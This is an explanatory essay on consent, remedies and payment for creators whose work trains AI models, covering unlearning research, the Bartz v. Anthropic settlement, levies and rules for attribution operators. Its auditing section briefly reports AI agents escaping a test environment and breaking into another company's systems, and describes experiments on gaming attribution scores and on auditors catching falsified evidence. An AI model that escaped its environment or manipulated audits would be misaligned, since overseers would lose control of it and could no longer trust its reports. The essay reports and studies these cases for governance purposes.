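Nobody has yet tried a consent assembly. Kyi and colleagues imagined examples of how one might work and asked an expert on citizens' assemblies whether the examples were realistic, so the evidence comes from assemblies on other subjects. Ireland has used them for same-sex marriage and abortion, and France for climate policy. Paris, Brussels and Copenhagen have made them a permanent part of city government. Assemblies organised with Anthropic and OpenAI have discussed what the public wants from AI. In one study of citizens' assemblies, 75 per cent of the proposed policies had the support of more than 90 per cent of members.

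These precedents show that ordinary people can study a difficult subject and reach agreement, but not that people who took no part would accept the result as their own consent. Voters expect to live under laws they voted against, whereas consent usually means that each person can refuse for herself.

Kyi and colleagues offer two protections for people who disagree. Groups with particular concerns could hold their own assemblies, as women and racialised people do in the generative AI example. Individuals could also opt out of the collective decision.

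The individual opt-out brings back much of the original difficulty. Suppose an assembly permits training on illustrations and Varga disagrees. The developer would have to recognise her pictures to leave them out, including the copies on other people's websites, so she would again depend on signals like the ones that now fail her. An assembly that refused permission would protect her better, because developers would not need to know who she was.

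The 75 per cent threshold also leaves cases undecided. If 60 per cent of members favour a use, the assembly makes no recommendation and the existing law still applies, which in the EU is the opt-out rule.

A larger assembly also gives a more precise estimate. If 75 per cent of a simple random sample of 100 people agree, the share of the whole population who would agree after the same discussions is probably between about 66 and 84 per cent. With only 30 members, the range widens to about 60 to 90 per cent. The uncertainty is larger than these ranges suggest, because people who accept an invitation may differ from those who ignore it.

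Under current data protection law, an assembly's approval would also not be valid consent for everyone it represented. Kyi and colleagues acknowledge that a group decision may not meet the GDPR's requirement that consent be specific. They suggest that assemblies could instead recommend default settings, which individuals could accept or change. That would resemble Shoptet's preselected refusal, except that a representative group would have chosen the default after studying it. A company that wanted the data could still try to influence the group, so the organiser would have to be independent.

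### Three organisations that wrote their own terms

Some communities already have organisations that can decide for them. For *Terms of Care*, Choksi, Huda and colleagues (2026) worked with three disability organisations whose members have dwarfism or visual impairments. AI image generators often portray disabled people badly, so each organisation agreed to assemble 400 photographs that showed its community as it wanted to be seen. The organisations wanted developers to train on the photographs but feared that other people would misuse them.

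The researchers interviewed the project leader at each organisation, held a 90-minute class on licensing and then helped each leader write a licence. All three started from the same Creative Commons licence, which requires users to credit the source and share any adaptations on the same terms, and added their own conditions.

An organisation in Kenya for people with visual impairments permitted AI training and research but prohibited changes to the photographs. Its leader knew of people who had turned pictures of disabled people into jokes online, and many of its members are children. An organisation for people with dwarfism prohibited use by for-profit companies and the media. It also ruled out any pharmaceutical or entertainment use, because its members did not want to be portrayed as needing to be "altered or changed". The third organisation considered allowing commercial use but banned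 surveillance and discriminatory profiling.

A robots.txt rule could not express any of these conditions, and a national assembly might never have thought of the one about drug companies. The conditions came from the organisations' own experience. The organisation for people with dwarfism, for example, had long refused requests to use its materials to market treatments, according to its leader.

But these licences do not show that every member agreed. The project leaders, who were also meant to help their communities form a view, made the final decisions. In the organisation for people with dwarfism, an elected board decides major questions by majority vote, and families with a long history in the group have extra influence. When the organisation declared support for Black Lives Matter, some members objected publicly. In response to the complaints that followed, it put some people on probation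 and cut ties with a company that sold products through it. Each licence covers a whole set of photographs, so a member who disliked its terms would have to keep her pictures out of the set.

The drafting also creates a legal problem. The Kenyan organisation started from a Creative Commons licence that allows people to change the photographs, then added a condition that forbids it. A developer could argue that the standard licence overrides the condition. Three of the five researchers work at Microsoft, which develops AI, so the organisations might want a lawyer with no connection to the industry to check the wording.

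The leaders worried most about enforcement. The Kenyan leader asked whether the terms were "just suggestions" and whether the organisation itself would have to watch for violations. Hugging Face, the platform the researchers discussed for sharing the photographs, displays a dataset's licence and can require users to accept conditions before downloading it. Neither measure would show what a developer did with the photographs afterwards.

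## What can be done once unauthorised use is known?

If the Kenyan organisation learns that a developer has trained an image model on its photographs in breach of the licence, it could ask the developer to remove the photographs' effect from the model, withdraw the model, stop using the photographs in future, or pay. Ines Varga could ask for the same if she proved that a developer had used her foxes unlawfully.

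### Removing a work's effect

The easiest response is to delete the files, which keeps the pictures out of later models but doesn't change the model already trained on them. That model draws foxes from its weights, which training on Varga's pictures has already changed.

The developer can remove the deleted files' influence completely by training a new model from scratch without them. This is called exact retraining, and nobody has to test afterwards whether any influence remains. But it costs as much as the original training run, and the new model will still learn Varga's foxes from any reposts left in the dataset.

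A developer that prepares for removals can retrain with less work. In *Machine Unlearning* (2021), Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues divide the training data into separate shards, train a model on each and combine the models' answers. To remove one picture, the developer retrains only the model that learned from it, which is a twentieth of the work if there are 20 equal shards. But if Varga's 340 pictures are scattered at random, every shard will almost certainly contain some, and the developer will have to retrain everything to remove them. Keeping each creator's work in one shard avoids this. Sharding can still make the combined system worse, because each model learns from only a twentieth of the data. It also can't help with a model that a company has already trained as a single network.

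For those models, researchers have developed approximate unlearning, which changes the existing weights instead of starting again. One common method continues the training with a new goal:

quantity to minimise = error on works to keep − λ × error on works to forget

The number λ sets how strongly the program trains the model to get the unwanted works wrong. The model retains the works if λ is too small, and gets worse at everything else if it is too large. Ideally, the model would end up behaving just like one retrained from scratch without those works.

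Weijia Shi and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods in *MUSE* (2024), on language models with about 7 billion weights that had to forget the *Harry Potter* books or a set of news articles. Most methods reduced the models' ability to recite the texts or answer questions about them. All but one left strong evidence of the removed texts that a membership test could detect. This evidence can be unusually large errors on a text as well as unusually small ones. Many methods also damaged the models' general abilities and worked poorly when removal requests were repeated.

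Other tests suggest that unlearning often hides knowledge without removing it. Developers routinely store a model's weights with fewer digits so that it runs on cheaper hardware. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024), Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues found that models treated with unlearning methods designed to preserve their general abilities kept an average of 21 per cent of the supposedly forgotten knowledge. After the researchers compressed the weights to four bits each, the figure was 83 per cent. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Deeb and Roger made models unlearn a set of facts, then retrained them on some of those facts. The models recovered 88 per cent of their original accuracy on the facts left out of the retraining.

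Newer methods may do better than these, but a rightsholder would still have to check the result from outside. If the model refuses to draw "in the style of Ines Varga", the developer may only have blocked her name. A membership test that finds nothing may be too weak to detect her work.

Even perfect removal may disappoint her. If no single artist much affects the outputs of a very large model, the retrained model will produce much the same fox and still compete with her work, even though she has enforced her refusal.

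### Withdrawing the model

Regulators have made companies delete models. The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, alleged that the photo storage app Everalbum had misled users about facial recognition and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. Under a 2021 settlement, the company had to delete those photos and any models it had developed with users' photos. In 2022, WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to destroy algorithms built on data it had collected from children without their parents' permission.

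These cases show that a regulator can treat a model as the product of unlawful collection and order its removal. They are weaker evidence for what a regulator could do about a general-purpose model with millions of users, because the companies lost fairly narrow systems and the orders came from settlements, which no court had to test.

American copyright law also lets a court order the destruction of infringing copies, and the *New York Times* asked for this remedy against OpenAI's models in 2023. Whether a model counts as a copy is disputed. In November 2025, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of memorised song lyrics. In the same month, the High Court in London held that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty Images' photographs, because its weights did not store them. The rulings conflict less than they appear to, because the Munich court had evidence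 of memorisation. Varga would be in a stronger position if she could make the model reproduce her fox almost line for line.

Varga would still have to persuade the judge that withdrawing the model was proportionate. American courts weigh the hardship to each side and the public interest before granting an injunction, and she owns 340 of the two billion pictures. But the threat of losing a model could help a large group of rightsholders negotiate a payment.

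### What data protection law offers

Varga's portrait clients have rights of their own under the GDPR. A client can ask the developer what personal data it holds about her. She can demand that the developer erase the data if she has withdrawn the consent it relied on, or if it processed the data unlawfully. If the developer relied on its "legitimate interests" instead, she can object, and it must stop processing the data unless it has compelling grounds to continue. She can also complain to the national data protection authority free of charge, or sue.

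These rights are easier to apply to a stored portrait than to a model's weights. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, said in an opinion of December 2024 that authorities must decide case by case whether a model contains personal data, partly by asking how likely it is that someone could extract the data. If a company trained a model unlawfully, an authority can order it to erase the affected part of the dataset or, where that is impossible, the whole dataset or even the model. But if the finished model is anonymous, the unlawful training should not affect the model's later operation. The client's remedy against the model may therefore depend on whether someone can extract her face from it.

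She also has to show that the processing was unlawful, and her lack of consent doesn't prove that. In May 2025, a Cologne appeal court refused a consumer group's urgent request to stop Meta from training on adults' public posts. The court accepted, in a preliminary assessment, that Meta could rely on legitimate interests.

Compensation is available for distress as well as financial loss. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a claimant must have suffered some damage beyond the breach itself, though it need not be serious. Enforcing these rules abroad can be difficult. When the Dutch authority fined Clearview AI €30.5 million in 2024, the company replied that it had no business in the EU and that the GDPR did not apply to it.

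Data protection law gives Varga very little help with her foxes, which are not personal data about anyone unless they carry her name.

### Stopping future use

If a developer can recognise a work, it can keep that work out of future models much more easily than it can remove it from one it has already trained. It can search new collections for fingerprints of excluded works, and it can compare a model's outputs with those works and block close copies. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Class Certification* (2025) in *Bartz* says that Anthropic could do both. The company needed to identify books partly because other parties sometimes asked it to remove particular collections, and partly to stop its chatbot, Claude, from reciting them.

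The same order shows that an author may gain little when a developer stops using an unlawful copy. Anthropic's models performed worse after the company stopped training on books from pirate libraries, so it looked for replacements of at least equal quality and, from 2024, bought and scanned printed books. Judge Alsup considered training on lawfully bought books fair use, so a developer could remove an author's pirated novel from its dataset, buy one copy, and train on the same novel again.

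### How *Bartz v. Anthropic* arrived at $3,000 a book

Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement is the largest recovery in any copyright infringement suit, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026). It is also the best test so far of how much technology copyright holders need to obtain a large payment.

The authors' lawyers had Anthropic's own files and messages, so they did not have to infer from Claude's behaviour which books the company had taken. In early 2021, a co-founder downloaded 196,640 books from a pirate collection called Books3. Later that year, he downloaded about five million copies from another, LibGen. Around June 2022, Anthropic compared its LibGen files with a third collection, PiLiMi, and in July it downloaded only the two million or so books it did not already have.

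Anthropic objected that there was no practical way to work out which books it had taken and who owned them. Judge Alsup was unconvinced, since the company had already done much of this work for its own purposes. The pirate libraries came with catalogues that listed ISBNs, the standard numbers that publishers give to books. Anthropic also found duplicate texts by comparing their hashes, which are short codes computed from the text. It did this because training on several copies of a book had made its models memorise the text and perform worse.

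Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025) doubted that this was enough. The catalogues contained errors, and people who digitise books have struggled for three decades to establish who owns the rights to many of them. The judge avoided some of this difficulty by narrowing the case, leaving out Books3 because its files had too little information about titles and authors, as Publishers Weekly's *Judge Rules Class Action Suit Against Anthropic Can Proceed* (2025) reports.

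Anthropic gave its roughly seven million LibGen and PiLiMi files to the authors' lawyers, who used them to draw up the list of eligible works, according to Anthropic Copyright Settlement's *Search Tips for Works List Lookup*. The Romance Studio's *Anthropic Settlement Portal Goes Live* says that about three million files were duplicates and 2.5 million works were in languages other than English. A book also needed an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent, and a US copyright registration made within five years of publication. The registration had to predate Anthropic's download or come within three months of publication. 482,460 works qualified, about 7 per cent of the number of files.

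Finding the owners took an administrator, more than 170 publishers and several writers' organisations. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) puts the administrator's expected costs at about $15 million, or $31 for each listed work. That is affordable when a work earns about $3,000, but it would far exceed the payment for a picture that earns half a cent.

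By April 2026, rightsholders had claimed 440,490 of the works, or 91.3 per cent. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who had taken over the case, approved the settlement on 20 July. The lawyers had requested $187.5 million in fees, and she awarded them about $101.6 million. Each claimed work earns the same amount, regardless of its sales. The novelist Courtney Milan, in a calculation reproduced by Writer Beware, puts that amount at $3,127 after fees and expenses, before interest.

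The sum reflects Anthropic's legal risk, not any calculation of what a book had contributed to Claude. American law allows damages of up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement, so the company faced a theoretical liability of more than $70 billion, as Wolters Kluwer's *The Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* points out. The authors who sued, however, could have lost at trial or on appeal.

#### Who was left out

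Writers whose books were unregistered received nothing, even if Anthropic had downloaded them. Some had relied on publishers who failed to register their work. One publisher, Macmillan, has offered to compensate its authors for the loss, according to *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement*, a guide from the Authors Guild, the main American writers' organisation. Foreign writers were at a particular disadvantage because foreign editions often lacked an ISBN or a US registration, according to the Guild's *Anthropic Settlement FAQ*. Several Italian publishers objected to the list, but Judge Martínez-Olguín held that people outside the settlement could not challenge it. Those outside the settlement keep the right to sue, which is most useful to those who can afford a lawyer.

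Authors on the list often have to share the money, and for most books still under contract, the default gives half to the publisher. Bloomsbury has 14,087 titles on the list, so Writer Beware estimates its share at about $21 million. Textbooks have no default split, so their authors have to work out the division from their contracts. A court-appointed special master settles disputes that the parties can't resolve, and nobody can appeal his decisions. In October, a textbook authors' association complained to the judge about how the process was working. PayAuthors' *Textbook and Academic Authors Association tells the Bartz judge the settlement's claim-dispute…* (2026) classifies the complaint as an allegation, and the association is not a party to the case.

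Owners of 1,802 works opted out of the Anthropic copyright settlement by the deadline, and about 100 authors and publishers who opted out have since brought their own lawsuits. Veltman (2026) reports in *Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling* that some authors who stayed in consider the payment small compared with the continuing threat from AI.

#### What the money did and did not settle

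According to *$1.5B Anthropic Settlement Ends Authors’ Class Action Lawsuit*, Anthropic must destroy the files it downloaded from LibGen and PiLiMi and any copies of them, except scanned copies, but it does not have to delete or retrain a model. Objectors asked for model deletion, source credits in Claude's answers and licensing schemes, but Judge Martínez-Olguín replied that these went beyond the scope of the settlement. The authors gave up claims about past copying but kept those about Claude's outputs and anything Anthropic did from 25 August 2025 onwards. The settlement therefore gives Anthropic no licence for future training.

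The first payments, of $2,203.56 per work or about 70 per cent of the total, were due in the week of 23 November 2026 for undisputed claims. *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins* (Faisal, 2026) reports that money reached authors that week. The Authors Guild expects the rest soon after Anthropic makes its last deposit, which is due within 30 days of its stock market flotation in November. Law360's *Firms Cut From $101M Anthropic Atty Fees Appeal To 9th Circ* reports that two law firms have appealed over their exclusion from the fees. A class member also appealed against the settlement's terms in August.

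#### What attribution tools contributed

Software that matched files with catalogues and registrations was essential to the settlement, but the payment did not depend on tracing anything from Claude back to its training data.

A membership test could have misled the court. Anthropic stated that it had not trained any of its commercially released models on any part of the LibGen or PiLiMi collections. If that is right, a perfect test of those models would have found no trace of the pirated files, yet Anthropic would still have owed money for downloading them. And if the company had later bought and scanned one of the pirated books, the test might have given a positive result because of a copy that Judge Alsup considered lawful.

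The authors had three advantages that Varga lacks: a court order for the developer's files, a standard number on almost every book and a public register of owners. Pictures scraped from the web rarely have a standard number or a registered owner. Better fingerprints and provenance records could help identify the files and their owners, so they may be the tools most likely to get illustrators paid.

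### Dividing a pool without tracing influence

Payments can be divided without influence scores. *Bartz* gave each work an equal share. Another familiar rule pays in proportion to how much people use or buy each work outside the AI system, as music royalties often do.

Suppose AI developers pay 1 million euros into a pool for 100,000 registered pictures. Together, the pictures earned 50 million euros in ordinary licence fees last year. Varga has 340 of these pictures. Lind has only 20, but they are famous. Okafor has 2,000 but sells few of them.

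| | Pictures | Ordinary licence fees | Payment by equal share | Payment by sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varga | 340 | €20,000 | €3,400 | €400 |
| Lind | 20 | €1,500,000 | €200 | €30,000 |
| Okafor | 2,000 | €50,000 | €20,000 | €1,000 |
| Everyone else | 97,640 | €48,430,000 | €976,400 | €968,600 |
| Total | 100,000 | €50,000,000 | €1,000,000 | €1,000,000 |

The first rule pays 10 euros per picture, and the second pays two cents per euro of ordinary fees. Lind receives 150 times as much under the second rule as under the first, while Okafor receives 95 per cent less. Both calculations are exact, unlike royalties weighted by an uncertain influence score, but the first rewards the number of pictures and the second rewards ordinary fees.

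Paying an equal share for each work rewards people for registering more works. Okafor could register every rough sketch as a separate picture, or fill the pool with AI-generated pictures. This is less of a problem for books, because most take a long time to write, and the *Bartz* list was also closed to new works. A pool that stays open to new works needs rules about what counts as a work.

Payment by sales is harder to inflate, but it gives the most to people who already earn the most. It also doesn't count work that creators show for free. Most of Varga's pictures are free to view on her own website, but they may be just as useful for training as Lind's. The administrator could divide half the pool by each rule. Varga would then receive 1,900 euros, Lind 15,100 and Okafor 10,500.

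Payments depend on the number of claimants as much as on the formula. Eleven days before the deadline in *Bartz*, rightsholders had claimed only 264,809 works. If the claims had stopped there, each work would have earned about $4,876, according to the Authors Guild's *Anthropic Settlement Update*. Each new member of an equal-share pool reduces the payment to existing members, so they have a financial reason to keep the entry rules strict.

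### Collective licences

A lawsuit pays rightsholders for past use, but a collective licence can pay them for future use as well, because a developer gets one permission from a body that acts for many of them. Copyright Alliance's *AI Licensing* (2025) lists such licences among the deals it cites as evidence of a growing market.

Since July 2024, the Copyright Clearance Center, an American organisation that licenses text for many publishers and authors, has included some AI uses in its annual licence for businesses. The licence allows employees to use covered articles in their company's internal AI systems. It shows that an existing collecting body can sell AI permissions without measuring each work's influence on the AI. But permission for internal use is much narrower than permission to train a public chatbot, so the licence's success is little evidence of what the largest developers would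 agree to pay.

Stim's music licence covers generative services themselves and, unlike the Copyright Clearance Center's licence, requires attribution reports. Both licences bind only the developers that sign them.

In *Europe at the Crossroads*, Helienne Lindvall, a songwriter and president of the European Composer and Songwriter Alliance, wants collective management to bring fair payment to all creators, "big and small". She objects that the AI deals signed so far have mostly gone to major record labels after litigation, and that outsiders don't know whether songwriters will benefit. Opting out alone, the usual alternative, is close to impossible for a songwriter who shares the rights to her songs with co-writers, publishers and collecting societies. Lindvall also insists on consent, so a collective licence that every songwriter had to join would not satisfy her.

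Some European laws allow an extended collective licence, which covers people who never joined the collecting society unless they opt out. Varga could receive money under such a licence even if she had never heard of it, but her silence would be treated as permission. In November 2024, Spain's culture ministry proposed such a licence for AI training. Creators' groups protested, and the ministry withdrew the plan two months later.

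### Mandatory licences and levies

In December 2025, a working paper from India's Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade proposed a mandatory licence for AI training. Developers could train on any copyrighted work they had lawful access to, and rightsholders could not refuse. In return, companies that made money from their models would pay royalties to a central body, which would pass the money on to rightsholders. A government-appointed committee would set the rates, for example as a share of revenue.

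The plan would spare developers the work of finding millions of owners, and small developers would get the same access as large ones. It would also entitle unknown artists to payment without a lawsuit, but creators would lose the power to refuse the use of their work.

Nasscom, which represents India's technology industry, also formally dissented from the proposal. Under the government's plan, creators would receive royalties but could not refuse to have their work used for training. Nasscom preferred an exception that would let developers train without payment on works they could lawfully access, unless the rightsholder opted out.

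A statutory levy is simpler still because it doesn't require a licence. Germany has charged one for private copying since 1965. Manufacturers and importers pay a fee on devices and blank media that people can use to copy music, films or texts, and collecting societies distribute the money. Nobody records what each buyer copied. In *Generative AI and Author Remuneration* (2023), the copyright scholar Martin Senftleben proposes a comparable payment from providers of generative AI, which collecting societies would use to support human authors. A levy of 1 per cent on AI revenue of 100 million euros would fund the pool in the example above.

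Like the taxes that Mantegna suggests, a levy requires no tracing or proof of use, so it can charge the wrong companies. A developer that had licensed all its training data would pay twice unless the law gave it credit for those licences, and it would need records to claim that credit. Creators worry that a government will set the rate low and treat the payment as a substitute for permission.

A legislature could apply a levy to existing models, from which nobody can reliably remove a single artist's work, and still require developers to get permission before training new ones. Varga would then be paid a little for the foxes already used in training and could keep her new foxes out of future models.

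## Who should run attribution tools, and under what rules?

A levy would make tracing unnecessary, but some collecting societies have already decided to try tracing. Stim divides the training part of its AI licence fee equally among the licensed works, and wants to divide the money from generated songs according to how much each work influenced them. It calls attribution "a relatively new and untested method" and requires monthly analyses partly to find out how well it works. In Canada, SOCAN is running a pilot to learn whether Musical AI's technology is accurate enough to base payments on.

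Whoever runs an attribution tool can change what a songwriter earns or lead her to wrongly accuse a developer. Someone has to decide what the tool is for before writing rules for its operator, and the people it affects want different things from it.

### Five groups with conflicting aims

*A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues, 2026) divides the people and organisations involved into five groups. It treats creators and readers as the primary groups, because creators produce the value and readers consume it. The other three groups are intermediaries.

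| Group | Role | What its members may want | A source of conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creators | Make the work | Income, reputation, support for a cause | Some want pay for their own work while using AI trained on other people's |
| Publishers | Distribute the work, usually after acquiring some of the rights | Sales, subscriptions, licence fees, prestige | Some license work to AI companies without asking its creators |
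| Platforms | Let creators publish or sell work, without editing it | Advertising, subscriptions, licence fees, more users | They can worsen their terms once leaving becomes costly |
| AI companies | Sell services derived from the work | Investment, subscriptions, more users | They want to keep revenue that creators want them to share |
| Readers and users | Read the work or use the AI system | Cheap and convenient access, sources they can trust | Many prefer a simple answer, while creators want exact quotations |

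Members of the same group also disagree. A novelist may accept training only if she is paid, while an academic may let a chatbot retrieve her papers for free as long as it cites them. A royalty system without visible credits would satisfy the novelist but not the academic. Wührl and colleagues conclude that a single solution for every case is neither possible nor desirable.

One proposal is to negotiate each use of AI separately, in three steps. The parties first identify who is affected and what the system will do. They then agree on what attribution should achieve, such as income for creators or answers that readers can check. They choose the technical design, which has three parts, only after agreeing on those goals.

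The first part is the unit, the thing that needs a source. Programmers may care about an algorithm, academics about a claim, and novelists about a character or narrative arc.

Next, the parties choose a criterion for crediting works. They could credit a work because it resembles the output, because it influenced the model, or simply because the developer used it. The choice can change which works receive credit for the same picture.

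The last part is a ranking rule, since hundreds of works may qualify and a user will read only a few names. Wührl and colleagues would credit rare elements before commonplace ones. They would also credit older works before newer ones, so that people could not collect credit by publishing copies, and would favour a source whose wider context resembles the output, such as a story with the same trope and a similar plot. If too many candidates remained, they would choose among them at random.

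Wührl and colleagues imagine a writing assistant that combines two criteria for paying authors. Every author in the training data would receive a share of a licence fee. If the assistant suggested something close to a rare element in an existing story, it would also show the user the source and send its author a small payment, then a larger one if the user kept the suggestion. The software this requires, which would have to detect similar narrative arcs across an enormous collection, does not yet exist.

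One real example is a deal between the AI company ProRata and an organisation that represents 99 per cent of the Danish news industry. ProRata's answer engine retrieves news articles, and publishers control which articles it can use. ProRata promises on its website to give content partners half the revenue. The deal shows that a well-organised group can get such terms. It is weak evidence that the three-step method works, because the parties did not set out to follow that method, and the deal may not reflect what individual journalists wanted.

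Wührl and colleagues acknowledge that some groups may be absent from a negotiation and that the outcome may reflect power more than need. Their five groups also leave out people who appear in a work but did not make it. Ines Varga's portrait clients, for example, have an interest in how their faces are used even if they belong to none of the five groups.

### A stated purpose and a published error rate

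Every score should carry a statement of its negotiated purpose, such as "for dividing output royalties among licensed portfolios", so that a songwriter, a judge or a journalist knows what the number can support. Without that statement, someone can use a score intended for a shortlist as an accusation. *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* warns that scores alone establish neither copying nor a right to payment, and that people should weigh them alongside independent evidence and the context.

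That warning comes from researchers whose own method performs well. To test it, they removed every training picture that ranked in the top 2 per cent for any of a set of generated images, retrained the model, and generated the images again. They then measured how well they could distinguish the resulting changes from those caused by removing pictures at random. Their slower method averaged 0.89 on a collection of art and 0.78 on captioned photographs, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

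These results show that the removed pictures mattered as a group, but not that each one mattered or how to divide 100 euros among their owners. An operator that uses the method for royalties would need to test the shares themselves.

The second rule is therefore that operators publish error rates for the stated purpose, measured on models of the relevant size. Otherwise a vendor could test its product on a small model and sell scores for a large one. The faster version of the method just described can attribute a picture in milliseconds, but it is specific to the model and dataset it was trained on. An operator would have to retrain and retest it whenever the developer released a substantially new model.

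Developers can make attribution tools easier to test. *Membership and Dataset Inference Attacks on Large Audio Generative Models* (2025) recommends that they keep a set of comparable works out of training, so that outsiders can measure how often a test wrongly reports use. Brando recommends independent test suites, which would stop vendors from choosing examples that suit their products. No suite can represent every artist, so published figures should show whether errors are larger for obscure creators than for famous ones.

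### Keeping the operator separate from the money

An operator with a financial interest in attribution scores may adjust them or fail to look for errors in its favor. Warner's agreement to buy Sureel, for example, would give a rightsholder control of an attribution provider. A provider paid by an AI company likewise has a reason to please that company.

The rules should bar an operator from owning, or being owned by, any company that is paid or accused on the basis of the operator's scores. They should also fix the operator's fee in advance, so that it does not rise with royalties or the number of accusations. A new operator could take over if either side lost confidence in the current one.

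Separating the operator from the developer does not prevent every kind of manipulation. In *FU-AUTHOR*, Keating, Torp and colleagues (2026) tested what a developer could do when a fully independent operator calculated the payments. The operator had authentic copies of the works and examined the same model the public used. The developer could not see the scores or change the method, but it could keep training its model, as developers routinely do.

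The researchers used a small language model trained on 20 books. In each trial, the developer owed nothing for five books and had to pay for the other 15. Additional training shifted credit towards the five free books. Under the TRAK scoring method, the paid authors' share of each dollar fell from 72 cents to 26. Under a second method, LoGra, it fell to 60 cents. An AI judge nevertheless matched the model's writing to the right book more often than before the additional training.

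The experiment is a warning, but it doesn't measure what commercial developers could gain. The model had about 11 million weights, a tiny fraction of the number in a commercial system. Its accuracy at predicting the paid authors' books also fell from 68 to 48 per cent, and few companies would accept that much damage to save on royalties. A milder version of the training cut the authors' share by 9 per cent under TRAK and reduced accuracy to about 60 per cent.

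The result is troubling because the developer broke no rule. An auditor looking for falsified records would find none, and the developer could truthfully describe the extra training as ordinary. Keating and colleagues conclude that payment systems must be incentive-compatible, meaning that participants who pursue their own interests within the rules should not be able to defeat the system's purpose.

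A contract could fix the total owed to outside creators before anyone calculates attribution scores, so that the scores only determine each creator's share. The developer would then save no money by shifting credit to free books, which would remove much of its incentive to skew the scores. The developer could still favour one creator over another.

Creators can manipulate scores as well. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution*, studied a system in which people regularly supply new training data and are paid according to how much it influences the model. Dishonest contributors could raise their pay to between 185 and 643 per cent of its normal level by making small changes to their data. The researchers tested image classifiers and text generators, and assumed that most of the training data stayed the same from one round to the next.

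*Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated* (2024) finds that people can manipulate the influence scores of items they choose. An operator should therefore keep each work as its owner first registered it, investigate sudden jumps in a contributor's income, and compare scores before and after each model update. None of these checks is conclusive, since an honest illustrator's income may also jump if many users want what they drew.

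### What an auditor has to see

An auditor who cannot examine the model and its records has to rely on whoever is under investigation. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, give a recent example from AI safety. After OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, three outside researchers investigated for six days at OpenAI's offices. They had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

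Goyal and colleagues then simulated audits with small neural networks to measure how much different kinds of access help. They varied how far into a model the auditor could see, how many queries it could make, and how much computing it could use. The three resources could partly replace one another. For estimating whether a model treated two groups differently, more queries and computing helped more than a view of the model's inner layers.

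Access was decisive when the auditor had to detect false evidence. In that test, the developer sometimes reported the model's answer to one question as its answer to another. Seeing the model's inner layers, especially the early ones, helped the auditor catch these substitutions.

None of the tasks involved copyright, so the results only suggest how to audit an attribution tool. For a routine check of royalty shares, a large sample of outputs may be enough. An auditor who suspects that the developer has supplied false evidence needs to inspect the model itself. In Keating and colleagues' experiment, all the evidence was genuine, so an auditor would need to compare the model with earlier versions to notice the shift. The developer should therefore have to keep those versions.

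Developers will object that this exposes trade secrets. Kochetkov (2026), in *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI*, proposes a compromise based on a study of 40 laws, court decisions and policy documents. Developers would record each work they collected, the date, and their legal basis for using it. A qualified third party could inspect the record and report to the regulator, while the public would see only a summary.

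The model for this auditor is a monitoring trustee in a French competition case about Google's dealings with news publishers. The trustee complained that Google made payment offers without explaining the formula. The competition authority decided that it would treat Google as having broken any commitment the trustee could not verify. Attribution systems should adopt the same principle, because otherwise a developer could benefit from keeping poor records.

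### Appeals and personal data

The next rule is a right to challenge a score before someone who did not produce it. The EU's code of practice for AI developers falls short of this. Rightsholders can send a detailed complaint to the developer's contact point, but Kochetkov notes that the code requires no independent audit. The company accused of misusing a work therefore investigates itself. Developers need the right to appeal as much as creators do, because they can lose customers over a false accusation.

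An appeal is useful only if someone can check the explanation for the result. A songwriter who sees only a result of "0.2", for example, cannot tell whether the operator missed half her catalogue. The operator should disclose the model version, the method, the matched works, the error rate and the date, and should keep the data needed to repeat the calculation.

The last rule limits the personal data that a registry may hold, because a database built to protect creators could otherwise expose them. Varga's collecting society needs a way to pay her and a fingerprint of each picture, but not the captions that name her portrait clients. It should keep her bank details and legal name separate from the records that developers search, and let her appear there under a pseudonym. A registry on a distributed ledger needs particular care because many parties hold copies, and nobody may be able to delete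 a name from all of them.

SOCAN sets two sensible limits in its pilot. It will use non-public information only for the test and then delete it securely, and it will test members' data only with their explicit permission.

Tracing outputs can also expose the people who requested them. A user's prompt may describe an illness or a private quarrel. In the consolidated lawsuits against OpenAI, a court ordered the company to produce 20 million chat logs and accepted OpenAI's tool for removing identifying details. Kochetkov points out that this let OpenAI edit evidence it held. A neutral specialist could remove these details instead. For royalties, the operator could use a random sample of outputs without learning who requested them.

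Some audit methods carry similar risks. *Revealing Training Data Exposure in Vision Language Large Models via Parameter Gradients* (2026) presents a test for training data that requires access to the model's weights. It warns that people could adapt related techniques to extract sensitive information, and treats the need for authorised access as a safeguard. A public search box that lets anyone test whether a stranger's portrait was in the training data would remove that safeguard.

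### Comparing five possible operators

| Operator | Access | Incentives | Cost | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its whole model and whatever records it kept | Low scores for outsiders may reduce its bill | Low, since it already runs the model | Weak without an outside auditor |
| Specialist vendor | Whatever its contract allows | To satisfy its customers and owner | Shared among many customers | Mainly to its customers, who may not include creators |
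| Collecting society | Reports required by its licences | To raise money for members, with less reason to help others | Usually paid from royalties | To its members |
| Public body | Whatever the law lets it demand | No direct stake in a score, but exposed to political pressure | Paid by taxpayers or through fees | To courts and the legislature |
| Court-appointed expert | Whatever the judge orders | A duty to the court, with a fee that doesn't depend on the result | High, and for one case at a time | Questioning by both sides, and appeal |

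The developer has the best access, though *DCS* (2026) notes that some developers never kept a complete record of their sources. But the developer is also the operator that most needs supervision. ProRata is in a similar position because it runs the answer engine, identifies the sources and shares out the revenue, although retrieval is easier to check than training.

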